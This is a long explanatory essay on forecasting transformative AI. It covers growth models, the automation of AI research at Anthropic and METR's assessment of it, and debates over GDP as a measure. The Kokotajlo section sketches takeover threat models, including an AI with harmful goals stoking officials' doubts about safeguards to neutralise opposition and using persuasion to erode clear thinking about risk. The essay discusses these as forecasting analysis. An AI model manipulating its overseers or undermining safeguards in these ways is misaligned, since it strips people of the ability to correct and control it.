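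McCluskey probably used a later version of the paper, since his figures match neither the January draft nor the March one. He gives the elasticity as 0.2 and says that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, while the March draft gives 0.3 and 9.6%. His disagreement doesn't depend on these figures. If robots can do every task that matters, Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth, and the remaining question is when such robots will arrive in large numbers.

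McCluskey goes too far, however, in concluding that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. If energy or factory construction became the scarcest input, a low elasticity would mean that it still limited total output, though machines might expand those inputs much faster than people improve at their jobs. His date for capable robots also assumes that the rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks will extend to physical work, where Kording and Marinescu expect slower progress.

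Earlier arguments for explosive growth are more cautious. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021), Tom Davidson considers the objection that limits to automation will prevent an explosion. He argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI workers could multiply much faster than people and that a larger workforce would also produce more ideas. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but they think no one should be highly confident of it, and physical bottlenecks are among the questions they leave open.

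These arguments mostly assume that machines can do nearly everything. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models produce growth of 20% a year or more once machines can do *all* tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model does too. A system that surpassed people at all cognitive tasks but few physical ones would not meet that condition, and its effect on the economy would depend on how quickly it helped to automate the remaining tasks.

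### Harm needs fewer links

Weak links affect economic growth differently from other ways AI could transform the world. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its risks forward. Making an economy ten times as productive requires improving nearly every essential task, whereas breaking just one may be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else would add little to GDP in the calculations above, but a criminal might use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Forecasters should therefore pay most attention to the tasks machines still do badly when predicting faster growth, and to the tasks they do best when trying to anticipate an attack.

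## The automation of research as the event to forecast

Unlike most other work, research improves the machines that do everything else. Some forecasters therefore now ask when AI can do the research that produces further progress, rather than when it will be smarter than people.

Karnofsky made this change in 2021, when he built a series of forecasts around PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. The term covers AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He had considered extrapolating how capable or impressive AI systems were, but could not find a scale that experts would accept. PASTA resembles the condition about scientists in his 2016 definition of transformative AI, but people could identify PASTA before the resulting technology changed the world.

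Forecasters also use two narrower milestones. An *automated coder* is AI that could do all the programming at an AI company. *Fully automated AI research* includes the rest of the job, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI on its own can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that, because of regulation or slow adoption.

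None of these milestones requires AI to match people at everything. Forecasters also don't have to choose weights for unrelated abilities, as in the example of Alder and Birch, because only the abilities needed for research matter.

PASTA requires much more than the other two. Biologists and materials scientists need someone or something to handle their samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. That is a good reason to expect machines to take over AI research first. But even AI research combines different abilities, as the uneven results of OpenAI's agents showed. AI might take it over piece by piece, without a clear date when it became automated.

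### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. They find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, so software efficiency has doubled. The company can then use the same chips to run more AI researchers, or better ones. These researchers look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

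I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines designed machines. Whether it does depends on the *return to research*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simplified example, each round is one doubling of cumulative effort, and the first round lasts 12 months. Research speed rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the company upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each round.

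| Round | Work needed | Research speed, return of 1.2 | Length | Research speed, return of 0.7 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 10.4 months | 1.6 | 14.8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.1 months | 2.6 | 18.2 months |

With a return of 1.2, the first round makes software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient. The second round needs twice as much work as the first, but research is 2.3 times as fast, so the round takes less time. With a return of 0.7, the first round makes software only 1.6 times as efficient, so the second round takes longer than the first. After three rounds, the first company's software is 12 times as efficient as at the start, which takes about 32 months, while the second company's is 4 times as efficient, which takes 45 months.

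In general, each round takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, where r is the return. If r is exactly 1, every round takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each round is 13% shorter than the last, so infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Something would stop this in practice, but the software might improve enormously first.

Automation matters even if the return is below 1. If a company went from a thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a hundred thousand, its progress would speed up at once and then gradually slow down.

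### Why a shortage of chips weakens the loop

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so effort is proportional to the square root of each. If the company can't get more chips for experiments, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 41%. With the same return of 1.2, the second round now takes 15.8 months and the third 20.9, so research slows down.

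The loop now speeds up if the return *multiplied by the researchers' weight* exceeds 1, but here that product is only 0.6. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, the weight falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows, and the loop eventually stalls however high the return is.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. But nobody knows how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, since the one study that tried to measure this in AI research was inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments must grow as models do. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

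Companies can also escape the shortage by selling better AI and buying more chips with the revenue. This second loop is slower because it requires building chips and power plants.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it. The model is "compute-centric" because it treats ability as a function of *effective compute*, the computing power of a training run multiplied by software efficiency. Companies increase effective compute by spending more, buying better chips and writing better software. In the model, AI gradually takes over research on chips and software, so both improve faster.

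Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily do 100%. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps as much as a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little under six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher. Assuming AGI arrives this century, he gave takeoff a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten. In his simulations, takeoff took about two and a half times as long without automated research.

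The factor of 10,000 is the weakest part of the model. Davidson notes that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and that chimpanzees probably couldn't do a fifth of our cognitive tasks even with the best training, which suggests a much smaller gap. But he acknowledges that the comparison treats intelligence as one-dimensional, while AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. So AI might pass the 20% mark with methods that don't lead to 100%, in which case passing it wouldn't mean that full automation was near.

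Davidson also separates what AI could do from what people use it for. He expected about three years between the 20% and 100% marks but around ten years for businesses to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in over 95%, provided the AI did what people wanted. He expected much shorter delays inside AI companies, which face less regulation and have a strong incentive to use their own systems. If that is right, changes in AI research should show up well before changes in the economy.

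### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published more about this than any other company. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the latest model as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

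Claude has improved most at reaching goals that someone else has set. In one recurring test, it tries to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

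The evidence about research judgment is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgment was improving, but not that it was better than the researchers', because Anthropic had chosen moments when the human choice was poor.

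In September, Anthropic combined evidence from across the company into an R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates each kind of research task from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

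The index shows a large change in how people at Anthropic work. But the company's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and a task could move from AL3 to AL4 because staff had begun to check it less closely. The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

The rest includes a lot of checking. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human review of code has also become a constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

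### METR's outside assessment

Research speed is harder to measure than research habits. The most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

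METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An index of benchmark scores put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR attributed around 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Researchers were mostly using the models as assistants. Contributions that AI made autonomously mattered less, although METR saw signs that they might soon become more important.

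In informal polls on Slack in October, some employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. This could be consistent with the company progressing twice as fast. If a little over half of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the whole would take half as long. But some of the difference is probably exaggeration, since people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

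Diario Popular also reports two reasons why METR's own estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, where models have improved fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

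Davidson guessed that AI might speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 when it could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks. METR's central estimate is around the top of that range, which suggests that either AI is closer to the 20% mark than its use in the economy implies or AI research is unusually easy to automate.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling of speed that comes from AI is not yet an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more staff or chips. This depends on three quantities, which they multiply together:

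return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. In the worked example above, research speed rose in proportion to software efficiency, so the second and third quantities multiplied to 1 and only the return mattered. As long as people still do part of the research, all three quantities matter.

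For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1, which is the boundary between the two cases in the example. For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much. With these values, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

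They then estimate how much each point has raised researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has added about 9%. That is below 15%, and it is probably an overestimate, because the fourfold figure comes from the staff poll and people are only one of the inputs to research.

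This is a reasonable first estimate, but it can't rule out that the loop has recently become self-sustaining, because the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the models became much more useful. If the staff's whole gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 was worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of software progress range from about 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training large models, to 10-fold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, the threshold is about 18% with the lowest estimate and 7% with the highest, so the choice of estimate alone could reverse the conclusion. Research effort may also be growing faster than it was, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that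 the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress slows until AI can help with another.

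### Research automation as a warning

The automation of AI research has an advantage over economic statistics as a warning sign, because AI companies adopt new systems before almost anyone else. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, growth figures would give little warning, but the pace of research might give some.

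*Full* automation comes too late for this purpose. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged it inadequate. The staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which is roughly what METR's later assessment found. A warning system should therefore track the speed of research and treat full automation as a later checkpoint.

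Outsiders can't easily track this. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that saying exactly what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

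That is a serious reason, and it will become stronger as the acceleration grows. But companies could release some useful figures without revealing much. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast software efficiency is growing, what shares of research spending go to people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Their suggestion that would be easiest to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show how much a shortage of chips would slow the loop.

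Determining whether research has accelerated is also difficult. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands in the coming weeks. Any claim that research has doubled in speed depends on the baseline period, and Anthropic's critics and defenders could each choose one that supports their view.

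Even if AI research keeps accelerating, it may not transform everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that improve AI software from the *broad* ones that raise economic output, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might therefore improve quickly at tasks a computer can check and slowly at the rest. A narrow system could still discover a way for AI to learn much faster in unfamiliar situations, which would quickly broaden AI's abilities.

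Physical and political limits would remain even then. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Weak links in the wider economy could delay the benefits further. Faster AI research would be strong evidence that better software was coming soon, but to date a new industrial revolution, a forecaster would also need evidence about factories, energy and the businesses that would have to use the software.

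## Economic growth and the automation of work as measures

If AI transforms the world, the change should eventually be visible outside AI companies, in how much people produce and in how much paid work machines do. Economic forecasts predict when growth will reach a given level or when machines will do a given share of work.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, roughly the world economy's recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years and grows to about 18 times its original size in 11 years.

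*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes a definition of transformative AI by Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy. She defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The usual threshold for "explosive" growth, 30%, follows from this definition. Because the definition assumes widespread use, such software could exist for years before anyone saw 30% growth. Cotra is therefore forecasting what software will be able to do, although she measures that ability in economic terms.

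Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth to describe how gradual the transition will be. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. People could tell whether the takeoff was slow as soon as either kind of doubling had happened, but the definition doesn't specify when the transition starts.

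The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. American TFP grew by about 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, so the threshold would be roughly 3.6% to 6% a year. The exact figure depends on the country and period used to calculate the average.

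These thresholds differ enough to change a forecast by decades. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040. That would be extraordinarily fast, but still less than a third of the rate Cotra's definition requires.

### Shares of paid work

Other forecasters ask how much paid work machines could do. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues surveyed attendees at three AI conferences about the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do about 22% of those tasks, and expected it to be able to do 40% within five years and 60% within ten. A straight line between the last two forecasts reaches 50% in about 2025 or 2026.

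Nobody can say whether that forecast came true, because there is no agreed list of tasks and no agreed standard for doing them. The list also has to come from a fixed date. Otherwise, the number of tasks that makes up "half of all tasks" would keep growing, because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann proposed a more practical version, which he called the economic Turing test. An employer takes on an agent for a job for a month or three months. If the employer then wants to keep the agent and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that job. Mann would apply the test to a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation, and would say that transformative AI had arrived when machines passed the test for jobs that account for half of all wages. This is close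 to Karnofsky's condition about jobs, but it adds a procedure for testing whether the condition is met.

The test covers the unwritten parts of a job, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the brief. But machines can replace people without passing it. Self-service checkouts would not pass as cashiers, but supermarkets bought them because they were cheap and customers were willing to do some of the work.

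| Proposed by | What has to happen | Growth it implies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable | About 30% a year, doubling in 2.6 years | Ability |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | About 19% a year, later 100% | Effect |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | TFP grows at least three to five times as fast as usual | About 3.6% to 6% a year for American TFP | Effect |
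| Gruetzemacher and others | AI can do half of the tasks people are now paid for | None | Ability |
| Mann | Employers would keep AI in jobs that earn half of all wages | None | Ability, tested in use |

### Tests built from paid work

Nobody has run Mann's test on a basket of jobs, but two benchmarks use real paid work. OpenAI published one of them, GDPval, in September 2025. GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. These are the mainly knowledge-work occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on things they had produced at work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

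The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. It contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects.

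Models have improved a lot since then, so neither of the first results shows what AI can do in late 2026. But the two benchmarks came out within weeks of each other, and those results gave very different pictures of how close AI was to doing paid work.

The choice of work is part of the explanation. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides, while many of the freelance projects need working 3D models or edited video, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. The freelance projects were also several times longer, and an AI can score respectably on short tasks but fail at almost all long ones. If a project has ten parts and an AI does each acceptably 70% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right less than 3% of the time.

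The judges also answer different questions. In GDPval, experts choose the better of two pieces of work, and they can prefer the AI's report even if both reports need another draft. In the Remote Labor Index, the work has to be good enough to pay for. Neither benchmark includes the weeks of conversation with a client or a manager that Mann's test would cover.

Both also rely on a list of tasks drawn up in advance. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* objects that having a real effect on the economy might require tasks nobody has thought to list. It therefore defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, which it measures by productivity growth. This avoids the problem of missing tasks, but it means waiting for the impact to occur.

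### From more code to more output

Programming shows that AI can increase the amount of work done far more than it increases the output people want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

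One would expect this pattern if writing code were one of several essential steps, as in the weak-links model, and the others had not sped up as much. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. The figures probably leave out some of the benefit, since companies may never release software they write for their own use, and new programs can take time to find users. Even so, a forecaster counting lines of code would have expected a much larger effect on the software available to the public.

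Revenue comes closer to what people value, because customers have to think the product is worth the price. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Even $70 billion is well under a thousandth of world output, which is above $110 trillion a year. But on these figures, revenue has roughly tripled each year, and at that pace it would reach a tenth of today's world output in less than five years.

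That calculation is a reason to watch revenue, but it is weak evidence for the date, because nobody knows how long the tripling can last and customers may be paying for experiments they will later abandon. Revenue can also understate AI's importance. If competition drives the price of a very useful model close to zero, its maker earns little even though its users gain a lot. A company that kept its best system for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

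*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short post on an online forum, asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP didn't show this, but the number of people employed as typists would have. Narrow statistics like this can show the automation of one kind of work long before it affects total output, but a forecaster has to know in advance which occupation to watch.

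### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that people who care about the risks of AI should not use economic growth to predict when transformative AI will arrive or to measure how suddenly it arrives.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the purpose of a forecast. People who want to reduce the risks need to know how long they have left to do it. He calls the end of this period the *point of no return*, after which people can do little to make the outcome safer. He thinks people would more likely lose influence gradually than on a single day, and they might lose it well before any AI did something dramatic. For instance, a company might deploy a system whose faults people could no longer correct.

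Kokotajlo then treats both the point of no return and faster growth as effects of what AI can do. He thinks it unlikely that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will speed up the world economy within the next couple of decades. Each event will therefore follow from some set of AI abilities after some delay. For the two events to coincide, the two sets of abilities would have to be closely related and the delays about equally long. He thinks anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

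This much shows only that the two dates could differ in either direction. To argue that the point of no return will probably come first, he describes a number of ways it could happen:

- An AI might be good at politics or war before it was good at everything an economy needs. New abilities also tend to be expensive at first. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
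- Building factories and displacing established firms takes years, and regulation can take longer. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two.
- An AI with harmful goals might only need to neutralise its opposition. If officials already doubted the people calling for more safeguards, it could simply encourage the doubts.
- A government or company might keep its best systems to itself, so that the technology existed and the economy hardly used it.
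- AI might make persuasion so effective that people could no longer think clearly together about the risks.

Several of these require no superhuman system at all, and in some of them the people who use the AI cause the damage.

If the point of no return comes before growth is noticeably faster, which Kokotajlo takes to mean about 9% a year or more, growth statistics are useless as a warning. Even if it comes later, the warning would be slow. Statistical offices publish output figures weeks or months after the period they cover and revise them later, and it takes a few years of unusual growth to rule out an ordinary boom.

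He makes a similar argument about takeoff speeds. If businesses take several years to deploy each new technology, the public might see one extraordinary AI product after another and become alarmed, which is what people usually hope for from a slow takeoff. Yet economic growth might stay at 3% until research accelerated sharply, and then jump to 300% without spending any time at 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. In another of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system soon gets past the point of no return, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow.

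Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that give people a better chance of coping: smaller failures they can learn from, several kinds of AI system, widespread concern about the risks, and no single project far ahead. He also includes how strange the world has already become by then. He accepts that this definition is imprecise, but thinks it is better to make a relevant definition more precise than to adopt a precise one that measures the wrong thing.

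### Objections to Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo reports that, in their conversation, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy a system and benefit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful, but it did not significantly change his view.

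Christiano's reply addresses the most important part of the argument, the delay between an ability and its effect on output. It is persuasive about software, which a company can update overnight, but less so about housing, medicine or electricity, where construction and permits cause the delay. These industries are a large part of the economy, so overall growth could stay modest even if AI spread through offices very quickly.

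Davidson thought AI would probably add at least $3 trillion a year to the economy before any system could disempower humanity, but even this warning might be easy to miss. That amount is under 3% of world output. Spread over three or four years, it would add less than one percentage point to annual growth, and many people would attribute that to a strong world economy. The increase would be much clearer in AI companies' accounts than in GDP.

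As the post's main historical example, Kokotajlo pointed out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to follow its old trend and did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. For many peoples, the point of no return came long before that acceleration. In the discussion of the post, Christiano objected to this comparison, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously.

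One problem is that growth was already unusual by 1700 in the leading countries. Britain's population had more than doubled in two centuries, which was very fast for the time. An observer who watched these countries instead of the world total might have noticed the change. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He still thought that European dominance was secure by the time the change became clear, but he conceded that the example supported him less than he had believed. Historical cases are a loose guide anyway, as he says, because it isn't obvious what in the age of empires would correspond to losing control of an AI.

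Other readers mostly strengthened the case. One quoted economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who report that technologies such as steam engines and computers may at first lower output because businesses must pay for restructuring before they benefit. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point. Another suggested adding foreseeability to the list of things that matter in a takeoff. A takeoff would be foreseeable if nobody built a system with some transformative ability while most influential people still thought that ability was more than a year away. Kokotajlo liked the idea and wondered whether to merge it with his existing items.

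Even if Kokotajlo is right, growth still matters to some people. A finance ministry that wants to know when tax revenue from wages will collapse needs a forecast of wages and output, regardless of the point of no return. The point of no return is also almost impossible to observe. People might argue for years about whether they had passed it, and if they had lost control in the way he fears, they might be unable to settle the argument.

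### How GDP can fail to show a transformation

Real GDP growth can stay low even after a transformation has plainly happened, because it is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on something and its quantity rises by 1%, that adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth.

Take an economy with two goods, digital services and personal care. People start by spending half their money on each. The quantity of digital services then grows by 50% a year, and care grows by 1%. As digital services get cheaper, people buy far more of them but spend a smaller share of their money on them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the figures look like this:

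| Digital services relative to care, compared with the start | Share of spending on digital services | Real GDP growth at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 50% | 25.5% a year |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 5.5% a year |
| 100 times | 1% | 1.5% a year |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.05% a year |

In the last row, digital services are still growing by 50% a year, but they have almost no weight, so the economy grows at about the same rate as care. If statisticians valued everything at the original prices, the thousandfold increase in digital services alone would make the economy about 500 times as large. With continually updated weights, the same increase makes the economy about twice as large.

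In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean*, John Wentworth uses this effect to argue that a smooth growth curve is almost no evidence about whether progress in AI will be smooth. American real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960, which seems to him far too little given laptops, smartphones and free maps. He argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has *not* revolutionised, so even after a huge jump in AI, the statistics would come to reflect whatever AI had not made cheap.

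But the shrinking weight may be correct. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one reader replies that if extra units of a good were still worth a lot to people, they would keep paying for it and its weight would stay high. The thousandth film available to stream on a given evening, for example, adds little to anyone's life. Wine made in 2058 can't be bought today and will be easy to buy in 2058, but nobody thinks GDP should record an infinite gain. The doubling in the example above may accurately measure how much better off people are.

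Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, identifies a deeper problem in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). He shows that real GDP is a consistent measure of prosperity if everyone has the same *homothetic* tastes, meaning that someone with ten times the budget buys ten times as much of everything. Real people don't spend this way. A billionaire doesn't eat a thousand times as much bread as a bus driver, but does buy things the driver never buys.

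In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. There is a limit to how much people can enjoy food, however much they eat. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music and just as much food as before. But real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, because people with plenty of food spend a growing share of their money on music. Eventually, real GDP is far lower than it would have been without the quartet. If quartets then disappeared, people would have exactly what they would have had if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP would still be lower.

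So GDP can rank two possible futures in the wrong order, even though it works well in other comparisons. Countries with a higher GDP nearly always offer better lives than those with a lower one, and most countries have become both richer and more comfortable over the past two centuries. But forecasters have to compare different paths that technology might take, and Trammell argues that the connection between GDP and prosperity is weak across such paths.

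He also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, while real GDP grows at a constant rate throughout. As a rough example, anyone can now open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. By the time the supply of a good grows enormously, people spend hardly any money on it. AI could do the same on a much larger scale if it invented new products as quickly as it made the old ones cheap.

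The statistics also have ordinary gaps. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that GDP systematically leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A reader of Wentworth's essay suggests that a cheap pill giving everyone 30 more years of good health might register as *negative* growth by putting much of the healthcare industry out of business.

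Economists can fill some of these gaps. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) describe a measure that adds the value of new and free goods. They run experiments in which people make real choices about giving up something like Facebook or their phone's camera for money. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the usual problem of new goods. It would not solve the problem of the string quartets, which comes from people's tastes and would remain even if statisticians measured every price and quantity correctly.

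### Measuring welfare by the value of life

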